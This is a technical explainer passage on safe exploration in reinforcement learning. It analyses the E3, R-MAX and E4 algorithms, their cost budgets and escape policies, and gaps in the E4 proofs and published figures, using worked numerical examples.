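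The exact limit is now known. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, let $\epsilon_T$ be the largest total difference $\|P - \hat P\|_1$ between the true and estimated next-state probabilities. If the rewards are exact and lie between 0 and 1, they prove that

$$|V_\pi(s) - \hat V_\pi(s)| \le \frac{1}{1-\gamma} - \frac{1}{1-\gamma(1-\epsilon_T/2)}.$$

No better bound in these terms is possible, because there is a pair of two-state models whose values differ by exactly this much. The usual modern form of the lemma has $\gamma\epsilon_T/(2(1-\gamma)^2)$ on the right-hand side. With $\gamma = 0.98$ and $\epsilon_T = 0.2$, the exact bound gives 41.5 and the usual form gives 245, although no two values can differ by more than 50. The usual form adds an error at every step, even after the two models' state distributions no longer overlap.

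For accurate models the improvement is tiny. To keep the value error below 1, $\epsilon_T$ can be 0.00082 under the usual form and 0.00083 under the exact bound. With two actions and ten possible next states for each, there are 200 probabilities to estimate. By Hoeffding's inequality, about 650 million tries of each action are enough to estimate all of them this well with 95% probability. That is far below $9 \times 10^{19}$, but more than most physical systems could manage. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) still uses a standard form of the lemma, and concludes from Lobel and Parr's result that further gains must come from training models differently.

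### Why one of the two plans always works

The explore-or-exploit lemma guarantees that an E3 agent is never stuck with two useless plans. Let $V^*(s,T)$ be the best $T$-step return from a known state $s$ in the true MDP. Then at least one of these holds:

- some policy has a $T$-step return of at least $V^*(s,T) - \epsilon$ in $M_{\mathcal{K}}$, where it earns nothing after leaving the known states;
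- some policy reaches an unknown state within $T$ steps with probability above $\epsilon/G$.

The proof follows the best $T$-step policy, $\pi^*$, although the agent does not know it.

1. Divide the $T$-step paths of $\pi^*$ into those that stay in known states and those that enter an unknown one. $V^*(s,T)$ is the sum of what the two groups contribute, with each path's return weighted by its probability.
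2. A path that stays in known states has the same probability and return in $M_{\mathcal{K}}$ as in the true MDP. The first group therefore contributes no more than the return of $\pi^*$ in $M_{\mathcal{K}}$.
3. If that return is at least $V^*(s,T) - \epsilon$, then $\pi^*$ is a policy of the first kind and the proof is finished.
4. If not, the first group contributes less than $V^*(s,T) - \epsilon$, so the second must contribute more than $\epsilon$. No path earns more than $G$. The paths in the second group must therefore have a total probability above $\epsilon/G$, which makes $\pi^*$ a policy of the second kind.

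In the restricted model, the agent's exploitation policy earns at least as much as $\pi^*$, and its exploration policy is at least as likely to reach an unknown state, so the agent doesn't need to find $\pi^*$ itself. Estimation errors weaken both statements slightly, so the algorithm explores when the chance of reaching an unknown state is above $\epsilon/(2G)$ instead of $\epsilon/G$.

Suppose a robot is in a room it knows. It can wait, which earns 0.2 per step, or push a door, which earns nothing and opens with probability $p$ onto a room it has never entered. Waiting forever earns 10. With $\epsilon = 1$ and $G = 50$, the lemma's threshold is 0.02. If $p$ is 0.1, a robot that keeps pushing is almost certain to get through within 196 steps, so it can explore. If $p$ is 1 in 100,000, its probability of getting through in that time is only about 0.002. Even if the next room were worth the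 maximum of 50, the chance of reaching it would add at most 0.1 to the robot's return, so waiting is within $\epsilon$ of the best policy.

### Counting the steps

The polynomial bound follows from counting how often exploration can fail. Each attempt takes at most $T$ steps and reaches an unknown state with probability at least $\epsilon/(2G)$, which is 1% in the example. In the worst case, the agent thus needs about 100 attempts, or 19,600 steps, for a single step of balanced wandering. It needs at most $S\,m_{\text{known}}$ steps of wandering in all, if the number of actions counts as a constant. Allowing for bad luck, the total for the discounted case is

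$$O\!\left(\frac{STG}{\epsilon}\,\ln\frac{S}{\delta}\; m_{\text{known}}\right).$$

The failure probability $\delta$ covers both inaccurate estimates in a known state and too many failed explorations. Once every state is known, there is nothing left to explore, so by the lemma the exploitation policy must be good enough. The agent may stop much earlier. For average reward, it must keep exploiting until it makes up for the poor returns of its exploration, which adds another polynomial factor.

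In the example, the bound is about $9 \times 10^{24}$ steps, before constants and logarithms. At a billion steps per second, that would take nearly 300 million years. Kearns and Singh called their bounds far too large to show that the algorithm was practical, but they had made no serious attempt to reduce them and expected the algorithm to do considerably better on natural problems.

Later bounds are much smaller, but they count the steps at which the agent's policy is more than $\epsilon$ worse than the best, whenever those steps occur. Strehl, Li and Littman (2009), in *Reinforcement Learning in Finite MDPs*, prove a bound of $\tilde O(S^2A/(\epsilon^3(1-\gamma)^6))$ for R-MAX, a simpler relative of E3, where $A$ is the number of actions. With two actions, this gives about $3 \times 10^{12}$ steps in the example. Lattimore and Hutter (2012), in *PAC Bounds for Discounted MDPs*, reduced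 the power of $1/(1-\gamma)$ to three with an algorithm in the UCRL family, and their bound gives about 25 million steps. If each action can lead to only two next states, their bound is smaller by a factor of $S$, and they prove that no algorithm can improve on it by more than logarithmic factors. Part of the gain comes from replacing Hoeffding's inequality with Bernstein's, which gives narrower intervals when outcomes vary little.

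### R-MAX makes the same choice with one plan

Brafman and Tennenholtz's R-MAX needs only one plan. Like E3, it uses an extra state that stands for everything unknown, but this state gives a reward of $r_{\max}$ at every step instead of zero. Any action the agent has not yet tried often enough leads there with certainty. The agent computes the best $T$-step policy in this fictitious model and follows it until $T$ steps have passed or another action becomes known. The agent never explicitly chooses between exploring and exploiting, and it may be unable to tell which of the two it is doing.

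The proof is similar to that of the explore-or-exploit lemma. Every reward in the fictitious model is at least as high as the real one, so the model's best policy appears to earn at least as much as the true optimum. This estimate can be wrong only on paths that reach something unknown, where the error in average reward is at most $r_{\max}$. So if the agent rarely reaches anything unknown, its real return is close to optimal. More exactly, for any $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, either the agent's average reward is within $\alpha$ of the best, or it tries an unknown action within $T$ steps with probability at least $\alpha/r_{\max}$. The argument also holds in games, where an opponent can block exploration, because the agent's model is accurate in the known states where the opponent keeps it.

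E3 and R-MAX can behave differently in the room with the stiff door. The discounted version of R-MAX that Strehl and colleagues analyse values the unknown room at 50, so pushing until the door opens is worth $49p/(0.02+0.98p)$. This exceeds the 10 from waiting only if $p$ is above about 0.5%. An E3 agent that doesn't know the best return keeps pushing as long as its chance of getting through within 196 steps is above 1%, which is true for any $p$ above about 0.005%. At $p = 0.1\%$, an R-MAX agent waits, because pushing would be worth only 2.3 even if the unknown room were perfect. An E3 agent keeps pushing, and once inside it has to try every action until the room is known.

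E3 may therefore explore states that offer no worthwhile reward, a drawback when exploring incurs high costs. But its separate policies for exploring and exploiting are easier to restrict. Bossens and Bishop chose E3 as the basis for E4 partly because of this explicit separation.

### Why E3 is unsafe under a budget

An E3 agent tries every action in every state it visits until that state is known, and unless it knows the best achievable return, it visits every state it can reach in a reasonable time. Costs affect neither of its plans. R-MAX has the same problem, since it treats an untried action as the most rewarding one possible, whatever it may cost. The bounds on learning time don't protect against high costs either. Strehl and colleagues point out that their definition limits how many times the agent acts poorly, but not when or how poorly.

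This kind of curiosity is dangerous for other agents too. In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) study agents whose performance eventually becomes optimal in any environment that a computer could simulate. They prove that if near-maximal reward forever is impossible, such an agent ends up either destroyed or permanently unable to reach its own destruction, which they count as incapacitated, because it has to keep trying everything. The theorem does not apply directly to E3, which has a finite number of states and stops testing an action after enough tries, but trying a fatal action once is still enough to destroy an E3 agent.

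E3 also doesn't plan how to return to known states. Its exploration policy only takes the agent to the first unknown state, and from there the agent wanders until it happens to enter a known one. Suppose every step among unknown states costs 1, the discount factor is 0.98, and the budget is 25. The agent uses up the whole budget in 35 steps, but making a single state known can take hundreds of millions of steps.

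Exploration can lead the agent into a trap, a set of states it cannot leave. The discounted theorem still holds when there are traps, since Kearns and Singh extend it without change to MDPs where some states cannot be reached from others. But it is less useful, because it compares the agent's final policy with the best policy from the state where the agent stops. A rover stuck in a crater satisfies the theorem if it does as well as possible inside the crater. Cohen and colleagues make the same observation about their own definition of optimality. Brafman and Tennenholtz argue that a learner without prior knowledge can't do better, for the same reason as in the "Heaven or Hell" problem.

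An operator can't fix this by computing a third policy on E3's model, because the model contains nothing about unknown states except that the agent never leaves them. E4's escape policy therefore needs a separate model of those states.

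## How E4 adds a cost budget and an escape policy

E4 keeps E3's division into known and unknown states and adds a cost budget, a policy for escaping from unknown states and a policy for recovering afterwards. Bossens and Bishop posted the E4 paper in 2021, and *Machine Learning* published it online in 2022 and in a 2023 issue. They designed E4 for an agent with a single life and no resets, so the agent's expected discounted cost from any state $s_t$ it reaches, written $C_\pi(s_t)$, must never exceed the budget $d$.

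### One cycle of the algorithm

The agent starts in a known state and repeats the following cycle.

1. It computes an exploitation policy and an exploration policy on the known states. If the exploitation policy's return is within $\epsilon$ of the best possible, the agent follows it for up to $T$ steps, where $T$ is the horizon time. Otherwise it follows the exploration policy for up to $T$ steps.
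2. If it enters an unknown state, it sets a budget $d'$ for its time there and computes an escape policy.
3. It wanders, always taking the action it has tried least often in its current state, until it has only just enough budget left to escape. Then it switches to the escape policy.
4. Once back in a known state, it follows a safe return policy for $T$ steps and begins a new cycle.

An agent that doesn't know the best possible return can explore first, as in E3. It starts exploiting when its chance of reaching an unknown state within $T$ steps is probably below $\epsilon/G$.

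| Policy | States it covers | Reward in the plan | Budget | What switches it on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploitation | Known | The ordinary reward, and nothing after leaving the known states | $l = d'' - 2\epsilon$ | Its return is close enough to the best |
| Exploration | Known | Zero in known states, $r_{\max}$ on reaching an unknown one | $l = d'' - 2\epsilon$ | The exploitation policy is not good enough yet |
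| Escape | Unknown | The ordinary reward, and nothing after reaching a known state | $d'$ | The cost so far plus the worst-case cost of escaping comes within $c_{\max}$ of $d'$ |
| Safe return | Known | For example, 1 in a known state and 0 in an unknown one | $d_s - \epsilon$ over $T$ steps, without discounting | The agent has escaped |

Here $c_{\max}$ is the highest mean cost of a single step, $d''$ is the budget for known states, and $d_s$ is the budget for the safe return and everything after it.

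Bossens and Bishop describe the escape policy as returning to known states as quickly as possible, but their formal definition gives the agent the ordinary reward in unknown states and nothing for leaving them. A planner that follows the definition will stay in a rewarding unknown state for as long as $d'$ allows. It is simpler to ignore reward and minimise the worst-case expected cost of returning to a known state. If that minimum is above $d'$, no escape policy can meet the budget.

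The exploration plan has a smaller flaw. It gives the reward $r_{\max}$ once, when the agent reaches an unknown state, and discounts it, so it favours fast routes over those more likely to succeed. With $\gamma = 0.98$, a 10% chance of reaching an unknown state immediately scores higher than certain arrival after 150 steps, because $0.98^{150}$ is 0.048. Removing the discount from this objective alone makes the planner maximise the probability of reaching an unknown state, as the proof requires.

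### Why the agent plans with less than the known-state budget

In known states, the agent's estimates are good but not exact. It therefore plans with $l = d'' - 2\epsilon$ instead of $d''$. One $\epsilon$ covers errors in the estimated model, and the other covers costs after the first $T$ steps, which the plan leaves out. If $\hat C(s,T)$ is the estimated cost over $T$ steps and $M_{\mathcal K}$ is the model restricted to known states, then with high probability

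$$C_\pi(s\,|\,M_{\mathcal K}) \;\le\; \hat C_\pi(s\,|\,\hat M_{\mathcal K}) + \epsilon \;\le\; \hat C_\pi(s,T\,|\,\hat M_{\mathcal K}) + 2\epsilon \;\le\; l + 2\epsilon \;=\; d''.$$

With $d'' = 10$ and $\epsilon = 1$, the planner accepts only policies with an estimated cost of at most 8. The operator can be sure that the planner will find one only if some policy has a true cost of at most 7, because the estimate may also be too high by 1.

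The restricted model counts no cost after the agent leaves the known states, so a policy can have a low cost in this model simply because it leaves early. The budgets $d'$ and $d_s$ have to cover the costs the agent incurs after it leaves.

### Wandering with a way out

The agent has few or no data on the costs of unknown states, so the escape plan assumes that every step there costs $c_{\max}$. It also assumes the worst transition model in the uncertainty set. While wandering, the agent keeps checking whether

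$$C(p_t) + \gamma^t \max_{P}\,\max_{a} \sum_{s'} P(s'|s_t,a)\,\hat C_{P}(s') \;\ge\; d' - c_{\max}.$$

The first term is the discounted cost incurred since the agent entered the unknown states. $\hat C_P(s')$ is the expected cost of escaping from $s'$ if the true transition model is $P$. The rule uses the worst action because the agent might take any action next, and the $c_{\max}$ on the right accounts for the cost of that action. When the inequality holds, the agent stops wandering and follows the escape policy.

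Suppose an agent enters an unknown room with a budget of $d' = 5$, $c_{\max} = 1$ and $\gamma = 0.98$. It knows from an expert that the only way out is a door that opens with probability 0.25 on each push. The expected cost of escaping is $1/(1 - 0.98 \times 0.75) = 3.77$. This is below $d' - c_{\max} = 4$, so the agent explores for one step. If that step costs 1 and leaves it in the room, the total becomes $1 + 0.98 \times 3.77 = 4.70$, which exceeds 4, and the agent has to start pushing. Its expected cost is within the budget, but it has gained only one sample from a new state.

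### Recovering before the next attempt

After escaping, the agent may have used most of its budget. If it explored again immediately, the costs of the two trips could add up to more than $d$. The safe return policy separates the trips by keeping the agent in known states for at least $T$ steps with probability $1-\delta$, at an undiscounted expected cost of at most $d_s - \epsilon$. By the definition of $T$, costs after those steps add at most $\epsilon$ to the discounted total, whatever the agent does. The expected discounted cost from the start of the return is therefore at most $d_s$.

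In many problems the operator can supply this policy directly, for example as an action that keeps the agent where it is. The policy may earn little reward, since its only purpose is to let time pass at low cost.

This works only because the budget is discounted. An agent that incurs a cost of 10 on every trip may meet the discounted budget throughout, but its total cost over a thousand trips is 10,000. E4 is therefore unsuitable for a resource that the agent can't replenish, such as a battery that has to last for the agent's whole life.

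To choose $d'$, the agent looks back at the known states it has recently passed through. Suppose it took $T_k$ steps from one of them to the unknown state, at a discounted cost of $C(p_k)$. The budget as seen from that state holds if

$$C(p_k) + \gamma^{T_k} d' + \gamma^{T_k+1} d_s \le d.$$

The three terms cover the way out, the time in unknown states and the return. The agent computes the largest $d'$ that each recent state allows and takes the smallest. The budget must also hold from the unknown state, which requires $d' + \gamma d_s \le d$.

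### The main theorem

Let $\pi^*$ be the best policy within the budget. With probability at least $1-\delta$, E4 outputs a policy $\pi$ with

$$V_\pi(s) \ge V_{\pi^*}(s) - \epsilon \quad\text{and}\quad C_\pi(s) \le d,$$

after a number of steps and an amount of computation that are polynomial in $1/\epsilon$, $1/\delta$, $S$, $1/(1-\gamma)$, $r_{\max}$ and $c_{\max}$. At any time $t$ during learning, the changing policy that the agent follows satisfies $C(s_t) \le d$ with probability at least

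$$1 - (UA\,\delta_\psi + \delta),$$

where $U$ is the number of unknown states, $A$ the number of actions, and $\delta_\psi$ the chance that the uncertainty set for one state and action misses the true transition probabilities.

Bossens and Bishop assemble the theorem from several lemmas:

- The constrained simulation lemma and the known state lemma extend E3's results from rewards to costs. They give the number of visits after which estimated returns and costs are both within $\epsilon$ of the truth.
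- The constrained explore-or-exploit lemma guarantees a useful plan. At least one policy within the budget either earns nearly as much as $\pi^*$ without leaving the known states or reaches an unknown state with probability above $\epsilon/G$. The proof follows $\pi^*$, as in E3, and uses the fact that costs are never negative, so $\pi^*$ can't cost more in the restricted model than in reality.
- The $l$-safe explore-or-exploit lemma keeps the cost in known states below $d''$.
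- The worst-case escape lemma and the safe balanced wandering lemma are meant to keep the expected cost in unknown states below $d'$, as long as every uncertainty set contains the truth. There are $UA$ such sets, so the chance that at least one fails is no more than $UA\,\delta_\psi$.
- The escape budget lemma adds up the costs of exploring, escaping and returning and shows that the total is at most $d$.

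The remaining $\delta$ allows for inaccurate estimates in known states, an unlucky series of failed explorations, and safe returns that stray into unknown states.

The paper's ten-by-ten grid has 91 unknown cells at the start and five actions, so $UA$ is 455. Keeping $UA\,\delta_\psi$ below 5% requires each uncertainty set to have at most about a 0.01% chance of missing the truth.

The bound on the number of steps has the same form as E3's. It allows for a single step of wandering on each successful trip, as in the room with the stiff door. Bossens and Bishop also work out the constant hidden in $m_{\text{known}}$, the number of visits that makes a state known:

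$$m_{\text{known}} \ge \tfrac{1}{2}\,A \ln\!\left(\frac{2}{\delta}\right) M^2 \times 144^2 \left(\frac{STG}{\epsilon}\right)^4, \qquad M = \max(r_{\max}, c_{\max}, 1).$$

For the grid, with $\gamma = 0.99$, $\epsilon = 1$, $\delta = 0.05$ and rewards and costs of at most 1, this comes to about $9 \times 10^{31}$ visits to each cell, which is infeasible even though the number is polynomial. Bossens and Bishop suggest starting with a large $\epsilon$ and reducing it later, and using Bernstein's inequality where rewards and costs vary little.

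The bound on computation also depends on a solver that finds the best plan in polynomial time. An ordinary CMDP linear program is enough for the known states, but the escape plan, as defined, must maximise reward while staying within budget under every model in the uncertainty set. In 2021 the paper offered only partial solutions, including a linear program that ignores uncertainty about transitions. Kitamura, Kozuno and colleagues (2025), in *Near-Optimal Policy Identification in Robust Constrained Markov Decision Processes via Epigraph Form*, present what they call the first algorithm guaranteed to find a near-optimal policy for such problems. *Efficient Policy Optimization in Robust Constrained MDPs with Iteration Complexity Guarantees* explains that the usual method of adjusting a penalty $\lambda$ does not carry over because these problems lack strong duality, the property that makes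 the penalised and constrained problems equivalent. An escape policy that only minimises its worst-case cost avoids this difficulty, because finding it is a robust MDP problem without a constraint, which dynamic programming can solve when each state and action has its own uncertainty set.

### What the operator has to guarantee

Safe exploration always needs some prior assumptions, as *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs* (2024) also notes, and E4 relies on many.

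The agent must be able to get from any state to any other quickly. Let $T'$ be the smallest number of steps whose total cost reaches $d'$ when every step costs $c_{\max}$. In the room with the door, five steps cost 4.80 and six cost 5.71, so $T' = 6$. The theorem requires the diameter to be at most $T' - 1$, which leaves one step for wandering. The same limit applies under the worst transition model in the uncertainty set.

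The grid example doesn't meet this condition. Crossing the grid from corner to corner takes about 18 moves, but even if the whole budget of 10 were available for escaping, $T'$ would be only 11. Bossens and Bishop acknowledge that the diameter is too large, but argue that the condition can be relaxed where moves are reversible, since an agent a few steps into unknown territory needs only a few steps to get back. This is plausible for a grid, but they don't prove a version of the theorem that covers this case.

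The uncertainty sets must contain the truth and still be small enough to plan with. Data alone can't achieve this in a new state. Bossens (2023), in *Robust Lagrangian and Adversarial Policy Gradient for Robust Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, uses the standard width for a set built from $n$ tries of an action,

$$\psi = \sqrt{\frac{2}{n}\ln\frac{2^S S A}{\delta}}.$$

(The accepted manuscript of the E4 paper has $1-\delta_\psi$ in the denominator, where $\delta_\psi$ belongs.) For the grid, with $\delta = 0.05$, this width stays above 2 until the agent has tried the action 40 times. Two probability distributions can't differ by more than 2, so until then the set excludes no distribution. Reducing the width to 0.2 takes about 3,900 tries.

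An expert therefore has to supply most of the information. In the grid example, the expert describes five kinds of location (the interior and the four walls) and what each action does there. The expert also supplies the 10% limit on failed moves (the true rate is 5%) and states that opposite walls are at least five steps apart. The agent can work out from its recent moves which walls may be near. For instance, after more than five moves east from the south-west corner, it has to consider the south and east walls but can ignore the west one.

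E4 needs some known states to start from and a safe return policy for every known state. This includes states that become known later, even if all their neighbours are still unknown. In the grid, the agent returns safely by choosing to stay in its cell for $T$ steps (461 if $\epsilon = 1$). If "stay" fails 5% of the time like the other actions, it will fail about 23 times on average during a single return. Near unexplored cells, any of these failures could take the agent out of the known states.

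The claim of near-optimal reward holds only if the best policy within the reduced known-state budget $d''$ earns nearly as much as the best policy within $d$. Safety during learning doesn't depend on this condition. The earlier two-action problem shows how the condition can fail. Action A earns 1 at a cost of 0.4, and B earns 0.2 at no cost. With $\gamma = 0.98$, a budget of 0.3 per step becomes a discounted budget of 15, and the best policy earns 40. If the agent plans with half that budget, it earns 25. Bossens and Bishop propose raising $d''$ towards $d$ once the agent knows most of the states.

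### Where the safety proof needs repair

The rule for when to stop wandering doesn't always keep the expected cost below $d'$. It averages the cost of escaping over the possible next states, so the agent may land in a state where escaping costs much more than the average.

Suppose each step in an unknown state costs 1, $d' = 10$, and $\gamma$ is so close to 1 that discounting hardly matters. Escaping takes one step from the near state and nine from the far state. The agent has already used the exit from the near state many times, so wandering selects the other action there. That action leads to the far state with probability 0.2 and otherwise leaves the agent in the near state. The average cost of escaping after the next step is therefore $0.8 \times 1 + 0.2 \times 9 = 2.6$. Under the rule, the agent keeps wandering while $t + 2.6 < 9$, which allows seven steps. The total cost is $k + 9$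 if it reaches the far state on step $k$, and 8 if it never does. The expected total is 11.3, which is over the budget.

The proof assumes that one step can raise the sum of past and expected future costs by at most $c_{\max}$. But moving from the near state to the far one raises the cost of escaping by 8. Lucky runs don't offset this increase, because the agent uses the budget it saves to wander further. Planning for the worst next state instead of the average one fixes the problem. In the example, the agent then wanders for only one step, after which it can escape at a total cost of either 2 or 10. This makes the agent more cautious, especially if the uncertainty set gives many bad states a small probability.

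The pseudocode in the accepted manuscript also differs from the theory in several places. After $T'$ steps, it switches to the safe return policy even if the agent is still in an unknown state, although that policy covers only known states. In the room with the door, the agent wanders once and has five pushes left. There is a 24% probability that all five fail, and the pseudocode doesn't specify what to do then. The problem is worse where unknown states cost nothing, as in the interior of the grid. The pseudocode adds up observed costs, so the total may never get high enough to trigger the escape, and the agent can still be wandering when the time runs out. An implementation should keep following the escape policy until the agent reaches a known state.

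The pseudocode also marks a state as known once any one action has been tried $m_{\text{known}}$ times, whereas the definition requires that many tries of every action. Because the escape policy may repeat the same action, a state could be marked as known before its other actions have been tried enough. In the accompanying solver, the penalty $\lambda$ falls when the agent exceeds its cost budget, but it should rise. Bossens's 2023 algorithm has the correct sign.

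The failure probability $\delta$ understates the risk over an agent's long life. The proof considers one arbitrary time and counts the chance of a failed safe return once, but the agent makes a new return after every trip. If each return has a 1% chance of straying into unknown states, the probability that at least one of 200 returns will do so is 87%. Similarly, the known state lemma applies Hoeffding's inequality to one transition probability and then uses the result for all of them. This second error is easy to correct by dividing $\delta$ among the estimates, which adds only a logarithmic factor to the number of samples. The first is harder to correct because the number of returns is enormous and each would need a correspondingly smaller chance of failure.

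Finally, the policy that E4 outputs may cost more than the theorem states, because the plan leaves out the reward and cost of entering any states that are still unknown. Leaving out the reward can only make the policy look worse than it is, but leaving out the cost makes it look safer. For example, a policy that leaves the known states with probability 0.1 and then incurs a cost of 20 costs up to 2 more than planned. An operator who deploys such a policy should therefore keep the escape and safe return policies running.

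### What the guarantee means for a single run

Even with these repairs, the theorem limits only an expected cost. In the worst-case escape lemma, the limit of $T'$ steps in unknown states doesn't follow from an expected cost of at most $d'$. In the room with the door, an agent that pushes from the start has an expected cost of 3.77, within the budget of 5, but takes more than six steps in 18% of runs. An escape that takes one step with probability 0.92 and thousands of steps otherwise would also meet the budget, because even an endless delay has a discounted cost of only 50.

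The diameter has the same limitation because it is an expected number of steps, but the proof of the escape budget lemma treats it as a maximum. For example, the door opens after four pushes on average, but 32% of runs take more than four.

However, a bound on the average delay is enough to bound the expected cost. Discounting makes each step add less cost than the one before, so a random delay never has a higher expected cost than a fixed delay of the same mean length. Four certain steps cost 3.88, compared with 3.77 for the door. Therefore, if the diameter is at most $T' - 1$, there is an escape policy with an expected cost below $d'$.

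The guarantee only weakly limits the cost of a single run. By Markov's inequality, the probability that the cost in unknown states is at least $2d'$ is no more than 50%. Bossens and Bishop suggest correcting for this by planning with a budget reduced by three standard deviations of a run's cost. If the standard deviation is unknown, they replace it with a bound based on how much the cost of a given state and action varies. That bound is zero if each state and action always has the same cost, even if chance determines which states the agent visits. For example, a run that costs 0 or 50 with equal probability, depending on the states visited, has a standard deviation of 25, but the bound would give no safety margin. Using half of $c_{\max}$ as the standard deviation of each step, as in the earlier example, avoids this error but can leave no budget.

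E4 does not guarantee a limit on every run. *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* (2026) requires every interaction during learning to satisfy the constraint, but it assumes a deterministic environment, where an escape route that works once will always work.

### No experiments so far

Bossens and Bishop's paper contains no experiments, and the grid is only a thought experiment. The paper's entry for code availability is "not applicable", and there appears to be no public code for E4. The repository *neural e3* contains a version of E3 that uses neural networks, with tasks such as mazes and a car that has to climb a hill. It could serve as a starting point, but its exploration method has no escape policy.

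In 2023 Bossens himself wrote that E4's theory was solid but that safety throughout exploration "comes at significant training costs". He added that such safe exploration had been studied in theory but not in practice. His own work turned to a different problem, where an uncertainty set is available from the start and only the final policy has to be safe. He tested his algorithms on inventory management and navigation. Bossens and Nitanda continued this work in *Mirror Descent Policy Optimisation for Robust Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2025), which presents a solver that needs on the order of $1/\epsilon^3$ samples, ignoring logarithmic factors, for an average regret of at most $\epsilon$. Such solvers could compute E4's plans, but developing them doesn't test E4's cycle of exploring, escaping and returning.

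The changes that would make E4 practical also weaken its proof. For example, Bossens and Bishop suggest that the escape plan could replace $c_{\max}$ with the estimated cost of an action plus one standard error. This would allow more wandering, but if the errors are roughly normal, the true mean cost would be higher than that about 16% of the time, or for about 70 of the grid's 455 unknown state-action pairs.

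More recent work on safe exploration often avoids the single-life problem. In *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026), the agent must stay safe in every episode, but each episode starts from a new initial state, so the agent never has to find its own way back from unknown states before trying again.

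## Setting the E4 budgets in a worked example

An operator who runs E4 has to divide the budget $d$ between exploring in known states ($d''$), time in unknown states ($d'$) and the safe return ($d_s$). The Escape Budget Lemma of Bossens and Bishop gives four conditions meant to keep the total expected cost within $d$. They use $D^+$, which is the diameter plus one step for wandering, and

$$d'_{\min} = d - d'' - 2d_s + \epsilon.$$

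This is what remains for unknown states, without discounting, if the agent spends $d_s - \epsilon$ on one safe return, $d''$ on the exploration after it and $d_s$ on the next return. $T_{\min}$ is the smallest number of steps, each costing $c_{\max}$, whose total cost reaches $d'_{\min}$, and $T'$ is the corresponding number for $d'$.

- **Diameter:** $D^+ \le T_{\min} \le T'$. Even the smallest escape budget must cover one step of wandering and the way back.
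- **Known states:** $d' \le \big(d - \gamma^{T_k+1} d_s - C(p_k)\big)/\gamma^{T_k}$ for every known state on the agent's recent path, where $T_k$ is the number of steps from there to the unknown state and $C(p_k)$ their discounted cost.
- **Unknown states:** $d' \le d - \gamma d_s$, so that the budget also holds from the unknown state itself.
- **Safe return:** $d_s \le \tfrac12\,(d + \epsilon - d'' - D^+ c_{\max})$.

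The safe return condition is easier to use in the form $d'' + 2d_s + D^+ c_{\max} \le d + \epsilon$. The operator determines these quantities before the agent starts, and the agent computes $d'$ on each trip.

### Dividing a budget of 25

In the paper's first example, $\gamma = 0.98$, $c_{\max} = 1$, $\epsilon = 1$ and $d = 25$, so the horizon time $T$ is 196 steps. The safe return budget $d_s$ is 5 and the diameter is 3, which makes $D^+ = 4$. The known-state budget is then $d'' = 25 + 1 - 10 - 4 = 12$, and the planner accepts only policies with an estimated cost of at most $12 - 2\epsilon = 10$.

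The safe return may cost only $d_s - \epsilon = 4$ over 196 steps, or about 0.02 per step, so the agent needs a way of waiting that costs almost nothing. By comparison, a discounted budget of 25 would allow 0.5 per step. Each extra step in the diameter also reduces $d''$ by 1. With a diameter of 13, $d''$ would be 2 and the planner would have no budget left.

The smallest escape budget is $25 - 12 - 10 + 1 = 4$. At full cost, four steps total 3.88 and five total 4.80, so $T_{\min}$ is 5 and the diameter condition holds.

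Now suppose the agent takes eight steps through known states, with the costs below, and then enters an unknown state.

| Step $t$ | Cost | Steps to the unknown state | Discounted cost of the way there | Largest $d'$ allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 8 | 4.11 | 19.66 |
| 1 | 1 | 7 | 4.19 | 19.07 |
| 2 | 0 | 6 | 3.26 | 19.64 |
| 3 | 0 | 5 | 3.32 | 19.08 |
| 4 | 1 | 4 | 3.39 | **18.53** |
| 5 | 0.5 | 3 | 2.44 | 19.07 |
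| 6 | 1 | 2 | 1.98 | 19.07 |
| 7 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 19.59 |

The tightest limit comes from step 4, because the agent spends more than 0.5 per step on average from then on. As a check, the costs seen from step 4 are 3.39 for the way out, $0.98^4 \times 18.53 = 17.09$ for the unknown states and $0.98^5 \times 5 = 4.52$ for the return, which add up to 25. The unknown-state condition allows 20.1, so it has no effect here.

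Bossens and Bishop then subtract $\epsilon$, because the agent checks only its last $T$ steps in known states. This leaves $d' = 17.53$. Twenty-one steps at full cost add up to 17.29, and a twenty-second would exceed the budget, so the agent can take 21 steps in unknown states. It needs three of them to escape, which leaves 18 for wandering.

The rule for when to stop wandering is slightly stricter. If every escape takes exactly three steps, the agent wanders for 17 steps and escapes at a total cost of 16.62. It then has to wait 196 steps. Even on this favourable trip, the agent gathers data in unknown states on only about 8% of its steps.

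### Errors in the published figures

Some of the printed numbers in this example don't match the formulas, so correct code won't reproduce them. Bossens and Bishop give $T_{\min}$ as 3, but their definition gives 5, and a value of 3 would break the diameter condition. They also list a path cost of 3.65 for step 4, where the formula gives 3.39. Their whole list of path costs fits a discount factor of 0.9 and a path with a ninth step that costs 1.

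The final budget of 17.53 is nevertheless correct for the eight costs in the accepted manuscript. The journal version adds the ninth step to the path but keeps the budget at 17.53. With nine steps and $\gamma = 0.98$, the budget is 16.98, which is enough for 20 steps in unknown states instead of 21.

The budgets also depend on the version of the paper. Bossens and Bishop posted a first preprint in November 2021 and a revision in June 2022. The algorithm in the first version has no safe return policy and computes $\epsilon$ from a formula. With the numbers above, that formula gives an $\epsilon$ of about 61 and a planning budget of about −97.

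The lemma itself also has a gap. The known-state budget $d''$ limits the expected cost of exploring, but the known-state condition depends on the agent's actual cost so far. In the example, 25 consecutive steps at full cost would leave an escape budget of 3.67, too little for one step of wandering and three of escape. After 30 such steps, the escape budget would be negative. The pseudocode computes $d'$ only after the agent has entered an unknown state, when it may be too late. An implementation should compute $d'$ before each step that could take the agent out of the known states, and start a safe return if the result is too small.

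### Exploring a grid with unknown walls

The paper's second example is the ten-by-ten grid. The agent should circle the edge of the grid without touching the walls. Hitting a wall costs 1 and leaves the agent where it is, and all other moves cost 0. The discount factor is 0.99. The budget is 10, of which 5 is for unknown states, enough for five steps at full cost.

On its first trip, the agent walks east along the nine known cells of the bottom row and enters the tenth, the corner cell (10,1). The only known cell next to it is to the west, so the agent can return directly to the known cells only if it can move west.

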